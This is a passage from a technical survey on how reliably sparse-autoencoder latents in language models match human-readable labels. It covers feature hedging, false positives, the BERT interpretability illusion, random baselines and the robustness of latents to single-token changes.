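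Failing this test doesn't always mean that a latent is polysemantic. A latent that fires on the written word "bank" in any sense matches the label "the word 'bank'" perfectly. If it is the most active latent both when "bank" means a lender and when it means a riverside, the SAE fails the pair, even if weaker latents distinguish the two senses.

### Correlated concepts in one latent

Feature hedging is the merging of correlated concepts in a dictionary that has too few latents. Suppose that a model adds the vector u to its activations when a passage mentions rain and v when it mentions umbrellas, and that u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The dictionary has only one latent for the two. Its activity is 1 when rain is present and 0 otherwise, and its decoder column is u + δv. By ordinary least squares, the reconstruction error is smallest when

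δ = P(umbrella | rain) − P(umbrella | no rain)

The decoder's constant term accounts for umbrellas in dry passages as well as a constant can. If umbrellas appear in 30 percent of rainy passages and 2 percent of dry ones, δ is the difference, 0.28. The latent then adds a small amount of the umbrella concept to every rainy passage, which is too much for the 70 percent without umbrellas and too little for the 30 percent with them. If rain and umbrellas were independent, δ would be 0 and the latent would represent only rain.

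Training also changes the encoder. Adding a small positive amount of v to the latent's row makes the latent more active when rain and umbrellas occur together, which reduces the error further. The latent can then also fire weakly on an umbrella in dry weather, which lowers its precision for "rain".

Hedging happens because the second concept has no latent of its own. Reconstruction error alone is enough to produce it, whereas absorption depends on a sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described the effect in *Feature Hedging* and found that it gets worse as dictionaries get narrower. Widening a dictionary can therefore reduce hedging but increase absorption.

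A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts if it can't use enough of them at once. Suppose that 20 percent of inputs contain exactly one of two concepts, each equally often, and 5 percent contain both. A Top-K SAE has a latent for each concept but may activate only one per input. With the columns u and v, it reconstructs the single concepts perfectly and loses one of the two whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.05. If we tilt each column towards the other by an angle θ, the error becomes

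0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is smallest, at 0.038, when tan 2θ = 0.5 (θ ≈ 13°). The SAE therefore does better with two mixed latents than with two pure ones.

If the SAE is allowed to activate both latents, the pure columns and some mixed columns all give zero error. For example, take the mixed columns d₁ = u − v/2 and d₂ = v − u/2. Then u = (d₁ + d₂/2) / 0.75 and v = (d₂ + d₁/2) / 0.75. Both latents fire even when only one concept is present, and the Top-K objective doesn't penalise this. So the allowed number of active latents can also be too high.

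Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) reported mixing in both directions in *Sparse but Wrong* and concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This conflicts with the usual practice of treating L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. The tilted columns also show that better reconstruction at a given L0 doesn't necessarily mean purer latents.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a very high L0 in Top-K dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. For each letter's main latent, they counted the letters for which it fired on at least half of the tokens. The average was one letter at an L0 of 160 and 8.9 letters at 640, while the latent's precision for its own letter fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The same model can therefore appear more or less polysemantic depending on the SAE's L0, though these results don't show that the latents mix concepts in exactly the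 way the calculation describes.

### Quantities without natural boundaries

Some features respond to a single property that comes in degrees. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) give the example of a feature for roundness in shapes that change gradually from squares to circles. The feature fires on everything round, but most strongly on circles, so someone who looks only at the inputs that activate it most will label it "circle". Kondapaneni et al. consider such a feature too ambiguous to be monosemantic, but its inputs too similar for it to be polysemantic.

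We could replace a continuous feature with several features that each cover part of its range. Suppose roundness runs from 0 for a square to 1 for a circle. One dictionary divides the range at 0.5, and another at 0.33 and 0.67. A shape at 0.4 belongs with the squares in the first dictionary and with the intermediate shapes in the second. Neither division is wrong, since the shapes give no reason to prefer one set of boundaries. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that such divisions could make two models that share the concept of roundness seem to have different, partly overlapping concepts. Their method also has this problem, since it presents a concept as a small set of similar images.

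When categories are fixed in advance, the middle ones are the hardest for a ReLU latent to separate, because it has only one flat boundary. If reviews lie roughly along a line from bad to good, one boundary can separate one-star reviews from the rest, but it can't isolate four-star reviews, which have neighbours on both sides. In a test on Yelp reviews, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier made the fewest errors on one-star sentences and the most on four-star sentences. Vague ratings may also contribute, since different people may give the same restaurant three, four or five stars.

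Other quantities need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. The models used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary with one latent for each day could have seven good labels, but the labels would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, which is visible only in the angles between the decoder columns.

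Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model keeps track of the number of characters in the current line, and the activations for successive counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions. Each sparse feature they found covers a range of counts. A label such as "around 40 characters into the line" may describe one of these features well, but the model represents a continuous count, and the division into ranges comes from the dictionary used to extract the features.

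A calculation for a circle of radius 1 shows why a dictionary can use many latents for one curve. Suppose that a Top-K SAE activates one latent at a time, and that the columns of m latents point to evenly spaced positions on the circle. Each point activates the nearest latent, which leaves an average squared error of

1/2 − (m / 4π) sin(2π / m)

The error is 0.064 with 7 latents, 0.017 with 14, and 0.004 with 28. Each doubling reduces the error to about a quarter, so no number of latents stands out as the natural one.

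Four latents, pointing in both directions along two axes, could reconstruct every point on the circle exactly if two of them were active at a time. An ordinary sparsity penalty discourages this solution because the total activity per point would average 4/π, or about 1.27, compared with about 1 for many latents spread around the circle. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE towards dividing a smooth quantity into pieces, even when that quantity has a simple exact description.

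In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) describe a range of conditions in which curved features take up so many latents that the SAE finds far fewer features than it has latents. They leave open whether SAEs for real language models are in that range.

Changing the encoder can make the pieces fit a concept better. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, designed an alternative to the flat boundaries of ReLU SAEs and to the fixed number of active latents in Top-K SAEs, which causes trouble when some concepts need more dimensions than others. Their SAE, SpaDE, gives each latent a position wᵢ in activation space and computes

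a = Sparsemax(−λ ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax converts the negative distances into non-negative activities that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. A latent therefore fires for inputs near its position, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In an artificial example with one concept surrounded by others, SpaDE's latents picked out the surrounded concept with a high F1, while those of ReLU SAEs did not. SpaDE can fit the shape of a concept more closely, but it also covers a curve with many local pieces, so someone still has to decide whether to label each piece or the whole curve.

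### Vague labels and divided raters

A label can be vague even if the feature isn't. Suppose raters look at eight portraits and decide whether each shows an old person. They all say yes for two portraits and no for two others. For two more, 60 percent say yes, and for the last two, 40 percent do. We can record these answers as fractions or round each to the majority view.

Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on the four portraits that the majority considers old and 0 on the rest. A second feature's activation on each portrait equals the fraction of raters who consider it old, so it rises gradually with apparent age. The table gives each feature's correlation with both versions of the label.

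| Feature | Majority label | Fraction of raters |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gradual | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Rounding makes the on-or-off feature look perfect, even though the raters barely agree on the boundary it matches. It also penalises the gradual feature for following the raters' uncertainty. F1 with a threshold of zero penalises the gradual feature too, giving it a score of 0.8, because it fires on six portraits and only four count as old.

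Replacing both the firings and the labels with fractions in the F1 formula doesn't solve this. The gradual feature then scores 0.76, even though it agrees exactly with the raters, because the formula multiplies each firing by its label, and 0.6 times 0.6 is only 0.36. Correlation doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to prefer it when a label is vague.

Fractions from a few raters are unreliable. If 60 percent of people would call a portrait old, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it old only about 65 percent of the time. The other 35 percent of the time, the rounded label is 0 instead of 1, which changes the feature's score. A two-to-one vote could also reflect either real disagreement about the word "old" or one careless answer. Repeating the question and including a few clear cases would help to tell these apart.

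A fractional label can reflect variation within a category rather than vagueness. Norrenbrock and colleagues used annotations that give the share of each bird species' pictures in which a person saw a certain attribute. A value of 0.5 for a red crown could mean that people disagree about what counts as red, or that only the males have one.

### Poor decomposition or missing words

Many researchers treat an ambiguous feature as a sign that the method has divided the activations badly. The calculations for hedging and L0 support this view, since they start with two separate concepts and the SAE mixes them. Combining features can also undo some ambiguity. In experiments on images, Zhang and colleagues found that the best single latent of a ReLU SAE detected tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.45, while requiring five latents to fire together gave an F1 of 0.77. Shi and colleagues note that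 when a single number stores two rare features, as f₁ − f₂ does, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost completely, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

An opposing view is that some features seem ambiguous only because human languages have no word for what they detect. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argue that machines have concepts our vocabulary can't express, and Cammarata, who argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. Vocabulary can also hide distinctions that a model makes. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that a language model might summarise black and brown patches as "dark" even though the classifier treats the two colours as entirely different concepts.

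These views lead to different predictions about new inputs. Suppose that a neuron fires on both cats and cars. If it detects one shape that they share, it should also fire on that shape in an abstract drawing, and it should stop firing on cats and cars when the shape is changed. If it combines two separate concepts, the change that stops it firing on cats should differ from the change that stops it firing on cars. Grouping its strongest inputs by name can't distinguish the two cases, because both would produce a set of cats and cars.

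Zhang and colleagues looked for unnamed concepts in another way, by examining tokens on which two latents of the Gemma SAEs both fire. They chose 120 pairs that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance and had a language model write a rule for each overlap. In 37 cases the rule fitted with an F1 above 0.7. Six overlaps had no describable pattern, even though some of those pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance. The other 77 lay in between, so most overlaps had no rule that described them well.

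The language model then compared each of the 37 well-described overlaps with what its two latents had in common. It classed 14 as the latents' evident shared meaning and 16 as only part of it. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for words meaning "outdated" overlapped on words about ancient times. The model classed the remaining 7 pairs as having nothing in common, but their overlaps were still clear concepts. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging, and both fired on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". The rule for this overlap had an F1 of 0.94. So two latents can together pick out a nameable concept that neither label suggests.

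A rule that described an overlap well usually did not lead back to the latents that produced the overlap. For each of the 37 rules, Zhang and colleagues collected all the tokens the rule accepted and looked for the smallest latent that fired on at least 70 percent of them. In 24 cases this was a third, much larger latent. The language model compared the meanings in 23 of these cases and judged them unrelated in 12. For example, one overlap's rule described farming terms, but the latent it led to fired on everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The farming overlap was still meaningful, since its rule fitted well. But the dictionary had no single latent for that meaning, and a search based on the rule would have found the wrong latent.

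The sorting into evident, partial and new meanings is less reliable than the counts because it depends on the language model's judgments. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether an overlap captured what its two latents shared, it answered yes for 38 percent of the overlaps with good rules and 37 percent of the others.

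## Features that fire when the concept is absent

A feature produces a false positive when it fires on an input that lacks the concept in its label. The share of its firings that are false positives is 1 minus its precision. Polysemantic features produce false positives whenever their labels name only one of their meanings, but a feature with a single consistent meaning can produce them too. Its label may be based only on its strongest firings, or on a single dataset. The feature may also track something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself, or respond to what the model is about to write instead of what it has read.

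### Strong firings and weak ones

Suppose a text of one million tokens contains 200 names of dog breeds. A latent labelled "dog breeds" fires on 180 of them. It also fires, nearly always weakly, on 2,000 of the other 999,800 tokens.

| Firings | On breed names | On other tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 150 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Weak | 30 | 1,995 | 0.01 |
| All | 180 | 2,000 | 0.08 |

Someone who looks at 20 of the strong firings will find about 19 breed names and probably accept the label, although it is wrong for 92 percent of all firings. The problem comes largely from the rarity of the concept. If the concept makes up a share p of the tokens, and the feature has recall r and fires on a share q of the remaining tokens, then

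precision = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

Here p is 0.0002, r is 0.9 and q is 0.002. If breed names made up 10 percent of the text and r and q stayed the same, precision would be 0.98.

Ignoring the weak firings raises precision to 0.97 and lowers recall from 0.9 to 0.75, which may suit someone who only wants a detector. But the SAE still uses the weak firings in its reconstruction. If strong firings have an activation of 10 and weak ones 0.5, the weak ones make up 40 percent of the latent's total activation.

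Cunningham and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own labels. The labels' scores fell significantly when they were tested only on random text fragments instead of a mix of random and top-activating ones, though the SAE latents still scored higher than the baselines. Some of the drop may have occurred because sparse latents rarely fire in a random fragment.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests each tenth of a latent's activation distribution separately. A language model gets four examples on which the latent fires, all from the same tenth, and one on which it doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. The test uses no label, so it can show that examples from one tenth have something in common, but not that examples from different tenths have the same thing in common. A latent that fired strongly on dog breeds and weakly on kitchen utensils could pass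 in every tenth.

Finding false positives requires comparing the weak firings with the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable sample, with up to 50 firings spread over the four quartiles of nonzero activation. Each quartile contains the same number of firings, so an even sample across quartiles estimates precision over all firings. In the dog-breed example, only about 4 of the 50 would be breed names. The sample also includes examples where the latent does not fire, which cannot reveal false positives. Some of these are chosen because a latent with a similar decoder column fires there.

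Another option is to base the label on the whole range of activation strengths from the start. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model snippets from every band of activation strength, along with some from documents where the latent does not fire. To check the label, a model uses it to predict which band each of 50 documents came from. However, the snippets highlight only tokens where the activation is above 10 percent of the latent's maximum. The dog-breed latent's weak firings would fall below that threshold, so the labelling model would receive those passages without the responsible word highlighted.

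### Error rates of confident descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons fire on words that don't fit GPT-4's descriptions of them. The researchers took 300 neurons with some of the best descriptions, those with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and searched a large corpus for words on which each neuron had a positive activation. GPT-3.5 then judged whether those words fitted the description. To test recall, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that did fit.

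The average precision was 0.50, so about half of the firings fell outside the description. The neuron for "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, and the one for "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. The descriptions were still informative, since their F1 was 0.56 with the right neurons and zero with random ones. But within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

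This precision isn't an estimate for ordinary text, because the generated sentences added extra cases of the concept. For a rare concept, precision on ordinary text could be much lower. But the test counted even the faintest activation as a firing, and a higher threshold might have removed many of the errors.

Vague wording makes such errors hard to count. Over 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover pasta. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their test, but anyone who uses the descriptions still has to decide what they cover.

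A linear probe that combined the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched a concept reached an F1 of 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69. Most of the improvement over single neurons therefore came from using more neurons rather than from choosing them by their descriptions.

More recent scores for SAE latents suggest fewer false positives. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label 200 latents from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and predict from each label which of 100 sequences activated the latent. The latent activated on 50 of them, at varying strengths. The average accuracy was 0.90, or 10 errors per 100 sequences. Even if all 10 errors were missed activations, they would make up only 20 percent of the 50 activating sequences.

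The two results aren't directly comparable, because this test concerns whole sequences. A label can correctly predict that a sequence activates the latent even if the concept appears in one part of the sequence and the latent fires in another. Repeating the test by Huang and colleagues on individual firings of SAE latents would give a fairer comparison.

### The BERT illusion

The classic example of a misleading label predates the use of SAEs on language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies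 out of bags and pockets. Each corpus suggested a clear label that was wrong for the other corpora.

To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets and 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four corpora, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

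Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which corpus a sentence came from, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region of activation space in each corpus. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences within one corpus often resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. The third is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

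In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences most distant from the others accounted for 48 percent of all top activations. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four corpora, but almost none would have by chance.

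The obvious precaution is to take examples from several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a mixed collection. It also studied neurons that each predict a particular next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. But the paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. It also did not study weaker activations, and a mixed corpus doesn't help much if the labeller sees only the top examples.

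The choice of text can affect scores as well as labels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measured how much of the difference between scores for descriptions of single weights remained when the researchers drew a new sample of text. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, 85 to 90 percent remained, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. The study did not test SAE latents, but the same check would work for them.

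### Descriptions of random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues also annotated directions chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top firings for these directions, about the same as for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues did not find the coordinates of the residual stream any more interpretable than random directions. A plausible description of a direction's top firings is therefore weak evidence that the direction has any special role in the model.

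Korznikov and colleagues extended this comparison to SAEs by keeping some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The latents got an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. But training could still adjust the encoder, which determines when latents fire, so the good score doesn't show that labels fit random firing patterns.

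A more direct version of this test fixed the encoder rows at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. So random directions can get labels that predict firings well above chance, though far fewer do than in the trained SAE. A feature can also score 0.7 while often firing when the labelled concept is absent. A label that correctly rejects all 50 silent sequences gets this score if it predicts only 20 of the 50 firings.

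In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, some trained normally and others with random weights. In many settings, the latents' labels scored about equally well for both kinds of model, though the gap was wider in small models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

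These labels can be accurate, because latents from the randomized models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which a label can name correctly. In the trained models, firings spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect from more abstract features, but this did not happen in the randomized models. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness separately and routinely comparing results with randomized models.

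### Correlates of the concept

A feature can also fire on something that usually accompanies the concept. Suppose 90 of the 100 recipes in a collection give quantities in grams or cups, and so do 10 other passages. A feature that responds only to such quantities fires on 100 passages, 90 of them recipes. If it is labeled "recipe", its precision and recall are both 0.9. In a collection of chemistry papers, the same feature would have a precision close to zero for "recipe".

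The 90 recipes with quantities fit both the "recipe" and "quantity" labels, so the evidence comes from the 20 passages that fit only one. The feature fires on all 10 passages with quantities that aren't recipes and on none of the 10 recipes without quantities, which supports the "quantity" label. Ordinary text often contains such cases, so researchers can look for them before they construct altered inputs. They should also read the false positives together, because the feature may track a property that those passages share.

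The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a grammatical feature, which should follow the grammatical contrast even when the words change. If a feature labelled "plural" responds only to particular nouns, the label names the wrong property.

A latent whose label describes the topic of a passage may be firing on something that only correlates with that topic. For example, a latent that fires on dates in contracts could be labeled "legal documents", because that label fits every passage in which it fires. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter out such labels. The model must judge each label by the words where the latent fires most strongly, and give no credit to a label that only describes the topic of the sentence.

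In a large dictionary, some latents are likely to correlate with a concept by accident. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested single latents as classifiers for many labelled datasets, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Some of the top latents had incorrect automatic labels, and some seemed unrelated to the meaning of the dataset they classified. Others made sense but worked in reverse, such as a top latent for deciding whether a historical figure is male, which fired on references to women.

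In one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the best single latents from SAEs with random encoder rows classified concepts with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for trained SAEs and 50 percent for guessing. Researchers who search tens of thousands of latents for the best match to a concept should therefore expect to find a fairly good one even among random directions.

### Features that anticipate the next word

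Some firings look like false positives because the concept hasn't appeared yet. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and a feature may contribute to that prediction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. The two fit together because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

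Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, of which 5 are the word "war" and 60 come immediately before it. Its precision is 0.05 for "war" and 0.60 for "the next word is 'war'". The other firings may not be errors either. After "bidding", the feature can make the model more likely to predict "war", even if the text continues with "process". Precision for the second label should therefore be measured against the model's predictions rather than the actual next word.

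Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to describe these effects. The first, VocabProj, calculates

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, such as a latent's decoder column. LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. Neither method needs a search for inputs that activate the feature.

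The researchers compared these descriptions with the usual ones, based on top-activating inputs, in two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study wrote text, then did the same with each of two random features. A language model then picked which of the three texts matched the description, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

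Input-based descriptions generally did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by large margins. Combining the two kinds improved both results in most cases, with a gain of 6 to 10 percent over the best single method for Gemma-2-2B. These results are good evidence that many features need two descriptions, one for what activates them and one for what they promote.

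Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE latents by hand. In 41 percent of cases the two were similar, and in 23 percent the output description was a broader version of the input description. In another 23 percent they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. In the remaining 13 percent they had no clear connection.

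Huang and colleagues had already found that descriptions of the inputs that activate a neuron are a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In tasks such as completing a sentence about the capital of Canada, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from another input and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons selected because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect.

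Output-based descriptions depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may fail for features that track something like a token's position. VocabProj does worse on the output test for features in early layers, whose effects later layers can still change. The input test, like other tests that use only generated examples, can miss false positives on ordinary text.

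## Features that change when the meaning does not

Suppose a latent labelled "delivery complaint" fires on "the parcel never arrived" but not on "the package never arrived". The label fits both sentences equally well, so the latent is fragile, meaning it lacks the stability that a full match requires.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, define two ways in which features and meaning can come apart. Let d_c be the distance between two inputs in meaning and d_z the distance between their features. The violations are

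close in meaning, distant in features: d_c(x, x′) < ε_c and d_z(x, x′) > δ_z

distant in meaning, close in features: d_c(x, x′) > δ_c and d_z(x, x′) < ε_z

The researcher picks the thresholds. For a single latent, d_z can be set to 0 if the latent fires on both inputs or on neither, and to 1 otherwise. The second violation then includes ordinary false positives, so it is more informative when d_z compares whole sets of latents. If a contract and a football report activate nearly the same latents, the labels would not be enough to tell the two texts apart.

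Both conditions depend on which meaning is relevant. A latent labelled "the word 'parcel'" *should* stop firing when somebody writes "package".

Fragility is also different from instability between training runs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that two runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and change the Top-K design to make the dictionaries more repeatable. A perfectly repeatable dictionary could still have a latent that fires on "parcel" but not on "package".

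### Useful patterns that people don't perceive

The study of fragility began with image classifiers. Researchers found that they could make a classifier assign a picture to another class by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Pictures changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the class but that people can't perceive. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

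They define a feature as any function f from pictures to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

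A feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all pixels divided by 100 has a mean of 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 97.7 percent of the time. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.1 toward the other class's average, a tenth of the pixel's standard deviation, the feature moves by 10 and its sign is almost always wrong.

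Ilyas and colleagues tested the argument with two new training sets. For the first, they built pictures that kept only the features used by a classifier trained to resist small changes to its input. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant. For the second, they built the pictures from an ordinary classifier's features, and the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

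"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set made of altered pictures. Each picture was changed slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, and was then labelled with that class. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, yet a classifier trained on it did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in normal pictures.

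If this is right, human labels will be incomplete for any classifier that uses such patterns. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite the result as a reason to measure polysemanticity without scoring features against human concepts.

### Disputes over non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they mention another researcher's examples that use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and argues for treating them separately from examples that do use predictive patterns.

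Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without class labels, for instance by restoring noisy pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, networks trained with class labels on pictures containing only non-robust features achieved 65 percent of their accuracy on normal pictures. For networks trained to remove noise, the figure was 14 percent. With robust features, the figures were 88 and 86 percent. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that the resistance gained from the "robust" training set largely disappeared under stronger tests.

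The result weakens the idea that non-robust features describe the world as well as tails and ears do. But the non-robust pictures came from classifiers trained with labels, so they may have lacked patterns that other kinds of network rely on. Someone who wants to explain a classifier also has to account for the patterns it uses, even if they wouldn't help any other network.

Non-robust features may also be more closely related to human concepts than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset, and only these would lack any connection to something people recognise.

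Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause, interference between features in superposition. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 1. Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training them for robustness changed their superposition. Robustness training also affected superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. They did not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so their results do not show whether doing so would change its robustness.

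The two explanations may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), robustness training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those features.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (EACL 2026) measured fragility in SAEs for three language models. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the Gemma-2-9B SAEs had about 16,000 and 131,000, and the Llama 3 8B SAE had about 131,000. The Llama SAE was a Top-K SAE, while each latent in the Gemma SAEs has its own firing threshold.

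Four datasets each supplied pairs of unrelated texts. The first paired harmful requests with harmless questions, the second business headlines with sports headlines, the third positive film reviews with negative ones, and the fourth sentences about art with sentences about science. Most texts had between 5 and 30 tokens. After each text, Li and colleagues added "The previous sentence is about" and recorded the latents at the end, where the model is about to name the topic.

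To compare two texts, they took the k most active latents for each and computed

overlap = (number of latents in both sets) / k

where k is the number of latents active on the unrelated text. For every model and dataset, they chose 200 pairs with a starting overlap below 30 percent, or 35 percent for the smaller Gemma. They then replaced a single token of the first text, or added one at the end, and averaged the results over all positions.

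The main results are for Gemma-2-9B with the wider dictionary, on the harmful requests. Changing one token to make a text resemble the unrelated one nearly doubled their overlap. Changes meant to move a text away from the original reduced its overlap with the original to between 20 and 30 percent, about as low as for two unrelated texts. The other models and datasets showed similar trends.

Li and colleagues also tried to switch single latents on or off, five for each text. They succeeded for over 60 percent of the selected latents, and for about 90 percent when trying to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activations. Many of those are probably dead, meaning no input activates them.

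Changes made for one model also worked on others, though less well. In later layers, it was harder to imitate an unrelated text but easier to move away from the original.

### Probes and synonyms

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own activations had changed as much as the latents. They trained linear probes to detect each dataset's broad concept, such as whether a headline is about business, and ran each probe on 600 altered texts. Compared with the original texts, the share of missed cases rose most for Gemma-2-2B on film reviews, by 4.5 percentage points. It didn't rise in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

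The second control used changes not chosen for their effect on the latents. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Averaged over these versions, the overlap with the original was about 70 percent, and none of the selected latents switched on or off.

| | Token chosen to change the latents | Synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original text | 20 to 30% | 66 to 73% |
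| Selected latents switched off | about 90% | 0% |

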